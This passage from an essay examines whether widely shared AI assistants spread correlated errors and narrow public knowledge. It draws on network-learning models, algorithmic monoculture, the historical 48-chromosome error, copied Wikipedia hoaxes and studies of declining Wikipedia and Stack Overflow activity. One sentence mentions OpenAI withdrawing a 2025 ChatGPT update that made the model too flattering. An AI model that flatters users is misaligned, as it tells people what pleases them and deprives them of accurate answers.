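People who had used AI on the earlier cases lost 2.6 percentage points to shared errors, compared with 5.3 points for people who had never had it. They seem to have learned from the AI without all learning the same mistakes. People who had used it in training lost 5.8 points, but their group's verdict was still better than that of the group without AI. These figures don't measure how similar people's errors are while they are all looking at the same AI's answer, as in the central example.

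### A source that everyone listens to

People also learn from one another, so a reference can affect even those who don't consult it. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) studied a model in which everyone starts with an independent estimate that is right on average. In each round, people replace their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates they listen to. If everyone is connected, at least indirectly, they normally converge on a weighted average of their initial estimates. A person's influence is their weight in that average.

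Golub and Jackson proved that as a group grows, its shared opinion approaches the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. Individual errors then cancel out. Otherwise, one member's error keeps a fixed weight in the final opinion, however many other people there are.

Suppose 1,000 people stand in a ring. Each listens equally to two neighbours and an encyclopedia, and the encyclopedia's editors listen equally to all 1,000 readers. When attention is mutual and equally divided like this, influence is proportional to the number of connections. The encyclopedia has 1,000 connections and each reader has 3, so the encyclopedia has 1,000 of the 4,000 total, or a quarter of the influence. With a million readers, it would still have a quarter. If the encyclopedia's original error is about 3, it will shift the group's final opinion by about 0.75. By comparison,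 a million people with errors of about 10 who pooled their opinions equally would be off by 0.01.

Golub and Jackson showed that any small group has this effect if everyone else gives it at least some fixed share of their attention, even indirectly. A dominant reference fits that description almost by definition. But the theorem doesn't establish how large the remaining error is. If the encyclopedia's influence were 1 percent, its error would move the final opinion by only 0.03, which few people would notice.

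The theorem also assumes that no member of the group is almost perfectly informed. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) notes that a group can safely follow one very influential member if that member's own error shrinks toward zero. According to Zollman's review of the field, when people differ in reliability, the most accurate networks are those in which more reliable people have more connections. A careful encyclopedia should therefore have more influence than a careless neighbour. But attention goes to whoever is prominent. In two experiments that Zollman cites, groups' estimates leaned toward the first guesses of their best-connected members.

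A more basic objection is that an encyclopedia or an assistant starts from what many people have written, not from one person's opinion. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes the model to allow for this. Its AI starts with no opinion. It averages people's beliefs, giving some people more weight than others, and passes the result back to everyone. The main danger then is giving some groups too much weight, for instance because they write more online.

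If the AI updates slowly, its designers can choose weights that improve the final opinion across a wide range of networks. If it updates too quickly, no choice of weights does this reliably, because the AI is mostly averaging opinions it has just helped to form. Acemoglu and colleagues also compared one global AI with several local ones, each drawing on people who know about a particular subject. The local AIs improved learning in every case the researchers considered, and replacing them with the global one made the group's opinion worse on at least one subject. These are mathematical results that assume people never change how much they trust a source, so the risk is real in the model but its size in practice is unknown.

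### Settling too early

In Golub and Jackson's model, a group in which everyone listens equally to everyone else does very well, since it averages all the opinions at once. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), reached the opposite conclusion about scientists, because they have to decide what to investigate. Once they all believe one treatment is worse than another, nobody tests it, so there is no new evidence to change their minds.

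He gives the example of four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. The two who think it is probably better try it. It is better, but by bad luck both get slightly discouraging results, each of which has a 40 percent chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse. When all four hear both results, their estimates fall to about 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent, so none of them tests it again. If the treatment is better, two such results would occur 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been about 56 percent, and she would have run another trial.

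Zollman then simulated groups of up to about a dozen scientists. Those who shared results only with two neighbours in a ring found the better treatment more often than those who shared everything, but they took much longer. Adding one scientist whose results everyone could see, as in the encyclopedia example, gave results in between. The harm therefore came from how much the scientists shared, not from anyone's central position, which makes it a different problem from the one Golub and Jackson identified. An assistant that told every researcher about every result at once would cause the same harm even if it never made a mistake.

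*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016), a reply to Zollman, argues that this happens only in a narrow range of cases. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. When the new treatment's success rate was raised to 51 percent, the advantage of sharing less fell to about 2 percentage points for groups of six, and at 53 percent it was effectively gone. Larger groups and larger trials also reduced it. Even with Zollman's original success rates, 100 researchers who shared everything found the better treatment 99.12 percent of the time. Sharing only with neighbours raised this to 100 percent, but took an average of 1,977 rounds of trials instead of 20.

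Rosenstock and colleagues don't dispute that a group benefits if its members go on disagreeing for a while. But they argue that there are better ways to get this benefit than keeping scientists ignorant of one another's results. For example, some scientists could test a treatment they don't favour. This seems right for assistants too. A research group worried about settling on an answer too early could assign people to different approaches and still let everyone use the same assistant.

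### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

In the central example, every user at least gains personally. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that users may not gain when they compete. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the remaining candidate it ranked highest.

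A simple example with invented numbers shows how the trap works. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's recruiters rank the candidates correctly 70 percent of the time and exactly backwards otherwise, independently of the other firm's recruiters. The algorithm is right 80 percent of the time, but it gives both firms the same list. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

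| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

A firm hires better people by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each gets 5.00, less than the 5.13 each would get if neither did. When the shared list ranks the candidates in reverse order, both firms pass over the best candidate. With two independent lists, one firm can often hire the person the other missed.

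With these numbers, the trap exists only if the algorithm is right between about 78 and 83 percent of the time. Below that range, a firm does better with its own recruiters when its rival uses the algorithm, and above it, the algorithm is accurate enough that both firms gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the trap exists under fairly general conditions, but the losses in their numerical examples are small. In one, the loss was about 4 percent of the total value of the people hired. In another, with three firms, each got 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also found that with some types of ranking error, sharing a list makes no difference or even helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to "pose a grave risk".

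### Which questions need agreement

People benefit most from agreeing when they have to act quickly or together on something that specialists already know. After an earthquake, a town is better off if everyone hears the same correct advice about whether to boil the tap water than if residents weigh a dozen theories. A central source works well for this. Zollman notes that a network with everyone connected to one hub spreads news quickly with few connections, though it spreads false news just as fast. Even in an emergency, agreement can go too far. If an assistant sends every driver down the same road out of town, traffic will block it.

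A group doesn't need diversity to answer easy questions either. For a standard engineering problem, Page says, one engineer who knows the answer is enough. Exploration is worthwhile when a problem is hard, several approaches look plausible and people can find out which is best only by trying them. Independent opinions are also valuable whenever someone will pool them, as in a jury's verdict or a forecast. These cases provide a statistical reason for the dissent Mill wanted, as long as the dissenters have some information of their own.

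A question can move from one category to the other. Doctors facing a new disease need to try different drugs at first, but once large trials have found one that works, continued disagreement leads to avoidable deaths. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the arrangements that keep scientists exploring can also delay their agreement on a successful theory.

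When people pool their judgments, they may be able to get both benefits by writing down their own estimates before consulting the assistant. In the central example, the average of the 1,000 people's estimates would be off by only about 0.32, and each person could still use the assistant afterwards for their own decisions. But this works only while the first estimates are independent. After years of using the same assistant, people's first estimates may already reflect its mistakes.

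## Do shared errors get corrected or built in?

People who work separately can still make the same mistake if they all know what answer to expect. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists believed that human cells normally had 48 chromosomes, the threads of DNA that carry the genes, instead of the correct 46. Many of them had counted the chromosomes under a microscope themselves.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

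Chromosomes are tiny, invisible without dye and tangled together for most of a cell's life. Before 1923, guesses at the human number ranged from 8 to 64, according to the magazine Distillations. The American zoologist Theophilus Painter then counted chromosomes in dividing cells from human testes and arrived at 48, two too many. Carr (2020), in *Painter karyotype*, attributes the error to a narrow point in one pair of chromosomes, which makes it look like two pairs joined end to end.

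Better methods didn't immediately correct the accepted human chromosome count. In 1952 the biologist T. C. Hsu found that soaking cells in a dilute solution spread their chromosomes apart, but he still reported 48. In *The Chromosome Number of Man*, Tjio and Levan (1956) improved on his technique and examined lung cells from four embryos. Of the 265 cells they counted, 261 had 46 chromosomes.

They also learned that another team had repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes in human liver cells the previous spring. That team had paused its study because it couldn't find the other two. Levan himself had earlier seen a cell with 48 and taken it as normal.

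*The discovery of the human chromosome number in Lund, 1955–1956* (Harper, 2006) attributes the long delay partly to the need for technical advances and partly to "the power of previously accepted conclusions". The interrupted liver study is the best evidence for the second cause, because its researchers saw 46 chromosomes and doubted their slides instead of the accepted count of 48. Tjio and Levan also thought that many older photographs, including one of Hsu's, fitted 46 better than 48. But they already believed the number was 46 when they looked, so their expectations could have affected that judgement.

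An expected chromosome count can influence which cells a careful observer throws out. Preparing a slide sometimes bursts a cell, and some of its chromosomes escape. Tjio and Levan therefore ignored low counts from cells that looked damaged, and suspected that the few counts of 47 or 48 included stray chromosomes. They were right, but a biologist who expected 48 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss an undamaged cell with 46.

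### Copying without checking

Textbook writers can preserve a claim by copying it from other textbooks, but the copies add no evidence for it. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould noticed that almost every school science book he consulted compared the size of an early ancestor of the horse to that of a fox terrier. He realised that neither he nor anyone he knew had any idea how big a fox terrier was, and he suspected that the textbook writers didn't know either and had copied the comparison. MDWiki's *Eohippus angustidens* dates his essay on the subject to 1991 and puts the animal's height at about 30 centimetres at the shoulder, so comparing it to a small dog isn't absurd.

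A false claim on Wikipedia can also gain a source when others copy it. In July 2008 a 17-year-old student in New York edited the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as a "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014) quotes a report that the student searched for the phrase about a year later and found it on hundreds of other websites. Newspapers including the Independent used the name, as did books from a few university presses. The name stayed in the Wikipedia article for six years, and Wikipedia came to cite one of the newspapers as evidence for it.

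By then, anyone who checked the claim would have found it in many respectable sources, all repeating the same joke. The name was also no longer entirely false, since people on the internet did call coatis Brazilian aardvarks.

Wikipedia's editors are much quicker to repair obvious damage than to remove a plausible invention. Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave reported in 2004 that about half of the edits that deleted most of a page were reversed within three minutes. In an experiment he described in 2008, the philosopher P. D. Magnus added small false claims to articles about philosophers. Editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours. He then removed the rest himself, so we don't know how long they would have lasted.

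### What changes with assistants

A publisher can correct the next edition of a textbook, but not the copies already in classrooms. A company can change what its assistant tells everyone within days, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Errors that a company hears about should therefore disappear faster than they did from printed books. But a company is unlikely to hear about an error that experts share. In 1950, specialists believed that humans had 48 chromosomes instead of 46, so they wouldn't have complained about an assistant that said 48.

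Assistants may also make errors harder to trace. Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit, which let journalists date the coati's nickname to a particular month. A private chat leaves no public record, so if someone repeats an assistant's claim in an article, a company may later train a new model on that article without knowing where the claim came from.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article themselves. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag the article, because a person wrote it, but the list came from the model. Writers have long relied on Google's top results in much the same way, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce, so there could be many more.

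### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Andrew Peterson uses a model of knowledge collapse to examine whether people would stop rare claims from gradually dropping out of the sources they use. If everyone neglected rare knowledge, it would become more valuable, and someone might take the trouble to look for it.

1. The truth is a bell-shaped curve. Well-known ideas lie near the middle and unusual ones in the two tails.
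2. In each round, 25 people choose how to learn. They can pay full price for an idea drawn from anywhere under the curve, pay less for an AI-supplied idea drawn only from the middle, or learn nothing.
3. All the ideas they learn become public, and the latest 100 make up public knowledge.
4. People earn more the further their idea moves public knowledge toward the truth. They use the results of earlier rounds to estimate which way of learning pays better.
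5. Every ten rounds a new generation arrives and takes public knowledge to be all there is. The limits on what AI supplies are then reset to match this narrower range.

Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, where they are identical, to 1, where they have nothing in common. After nine generations the distance was 0.09 if AI was no cheaper than traditional learning, 0.22 if it was 20 percent cheaper and 0.40 if it was half the price.

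These results depend heavily on how much AI leaves out. In the main version, AI supplies only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which excludes over two-fifths of the curve. When Peterson moved the limit to two standard deviations, so that AI omitted only very rare ideas, the effect was minimal. A real assistant may leave grain prices out of a list of a war's standard causes, but it can often discuss them if someone asks. The model also doesn't let AI make rare knowledge easier to find.

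The arrival of new generations matters just as much. Without them, public knowledge loses some of the rare ideas in its tails, then stops narrowing. It keeps narrowing only if each generation assumes that the knowledge it inherits is all there is, though how often generations arrive makes little difference. People in the model who learned faster from earlier rounds also did better, because they noticed sooner that rare ideas had become valuable. Peterson describes the curve as a metaphor, so the figures show how his assumptions interact and aren't a forecast.

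In a different model, the danger is that people put less effort into learning. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that someone who works out a problem learns about their own situation and also adds a little to what everyone knows. A farmer who investigates why her beans died may discover something useful to her neighbours. If an AI agent tells her what to plant, she may get a better harvest without investigating, but her neighbours learn nothing. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that, in the extreme case, society's stock of useful general knowledge gradually disappears.

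*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that this risk is real but objects that the result depends on how much less effort people make when AI helps them, which wasn't measured for the model. It also questions the model's assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. If an agent could work out why the beans died and publish the answer, the neighbours might learn more than before.

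People can also go back to learning for themselves when copying fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn from an AI that followed the population's average. The AI gave the population no lasting advantage, because copying takes each person little effort but adds no new information. The population did gain a lasting advantage when people could override the AI and relearn something after copying had failed. To do that, people have to be able to tell that copying has failed. Someone whose beans die will notice, but someone who is wrong about how many chromosomes humans have may never find out.

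### The lock-in hypothesis

Peterson's model is about rare ideas disappearing, while *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is about a population becoming certain of something false. The paper suggests that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until evidence can hardly change anyone's mind.

In their mathematical model, everyone keeps receiving new, imperfect evidence about some quantity. People share their beliefs with an AI, which combines them and reports the result. The mistake is that each user treats this report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinion. The AI makes the same mistake about what users tell it next. Whether the mistake grows depends on

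number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

Trust of 1 means counting someone else's belief as heavily as one's own. With 100 users and both kinds of trust at 0.2, multiplying the three numbers gives 4, so old opinions count four times as heavily after each trip around the loop. New evidence arrives at a steady rate, so old opinions increasingly outweigh it. If both kinds of trust are 0.05, the product is 0.25 and the influence of old opinions fades. Qiu and colleagues proved that everyone eventually finds the truth if the product is 1 or less, and that nobody does if it is greater than 1. In 15 simulated runs with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false value every time.

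Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so having millions of users would not necessarily cross that threshold. If the AI gave each of 100 users a trust of 0.01, the product would equal the users' trust in the AI, and it would exceed 1 only if they trusted the AI more than themselves.

Qiu and colleagues next used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to simulate 100 people. These simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising their opinions. On all four disputed questions, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. The researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the result illustrates the idea but doesn't show that real people would behave the same way.

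Their evidence from real users is 837,989 conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Over the year of data, variety on those subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. For a more specific test, they examined three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. Variety started to follow a lower path after each switch, as the hypothesis predicts.

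When Qiu and colleagues followed the heaviest users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A newer version might attract different tasks, for instance. The messages also show what people discussed with a chatbot, which may differ from what they believed.

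### Would several models slow the decline?

If one model trained on its own output repeats its mistakes, several different models might correct one another. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 small models. Each group got the same amount of human-written text, split equally among its models. Each model trained on its share and then wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text within each group, divided it up again and used it for the next round of training, ten times in all.

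Hodel and West judged the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts human text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the human text rather than a share of it, but it deteriorated quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four did best. The group of 16 began with the worst scores and improved over time. Hodel and West found this pattern in two families of models.

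Further experiments used conditions closer to real life. With models almost three times as large, the single model deteriorated more and the best number of models rose from 4 to 16. Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with human text in each round helped the single model most, which narrowed its disadvantage, but hardly changed the best number of models.

This is good evidence that variety among models can slow their decline when they are trained mostly on one another's text. But perplexity doesn't measure whether a model's claims are true or how many unusual ideas it contains. The largest models in the experiment had about 350 million weights, whereas Hodel and West think leading models probably have trillions. Above all, each model in a group started with different text. Rival companies train their models on much the same text, so four assistants from four companies may offer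 less protection against decline than four models did in the experiment.

### Are assistants weakening the sources they depend on?

People can keep correcting AI models only if someone keeps producing and checking knowledge outside them. Wikipedia's human page views were about 8 percent lower in 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Wikimedia Foundation figures cited by Pew Research Center. Gizmodo's *AI Is Killing Wikipedia's Human Traffic* explains that the foundation discovered the fall after an apparent surge of readers in Brazil turned out to be mostly bots. The article attributes the fall to both AI and social media, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

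*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) provides somewhat better evidence about chatbots. After ChatGPT launched, articles that resembled what it would write on the same subject lost views compared with articles that didn't. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that Google's AI Overviews reduced search traffic to English Wikipedia by about 5 percent, while *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an estimate of about 15 percent. Google disputes the measure behind a 5 percent figure, according to Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026).

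A fall in readers matters for accuracy if it leads to a fall in editors. The foundation warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports. The evidence is thin so far. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* found signs that articles resembling ChatGPT's output also received fewer edits, especially new articles, but the result was inconclusive. People who only wanted to look up a date may never have edited, so Wikipedia could lose them without losing many corrections. Contributors may also react more slowly than readers.

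The effect on question sites is clearer. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs reported in 2024 that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's launch, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. A programmer may be just as well served by ChatGPT, but answers on Stack Overflow are public, so other programmers can correct them and later models can learn from the corrections.

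### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Retrieval has the most direct support, since Wright and colleagues found that models made more varied claims when they could use web pages. It can also let an assistant pick up a correction before its company trains a new model. But retrieval helps only if the pages contain something the model didn't supply itself. In the simulations reported in *RAG Collapse*, a model's answers narrowed when it retrieved its own earlier writing. Favouring human authors would only partly help, because of articles like the one about the best films. Retrieval therefore makes it more important to support people who do original reporting and research, as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* also recommends.

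Several independent models could also help, but independence is hard to achieve, as Grokipedia's copying from Wikipedia showed. Hodel and West propose that governments monitor how similar models are to one another and subsidise specialised ones trained on less common text. That would address the problem more directly than encouraging more companies to build the same kind of assistant. Nobody has tested whether their proposal would make the public's beliefs more accurate.

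There is less evidence that it helps to show where experts disagree. In Leung and Urminsky's experiment on ageing, people found a chatbot's broader answer just as useful as a narrower one, so assistants could probably give broader answers without annoying users. But the experiment didn't test whether those answers made people better at spotting errors. Showing disagreement also wouldn't reveal an error that experts share, such as the wrong number of human chromosomes they agreed on in 1950.

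An assistant could still have described the evidence for 48 and how hard it was to count chromosomes. That might have given a curious student a reason to count them again. Tjio and Levan printed photographs of their cells next to their result, so that readers could count the chromosomes themselves.
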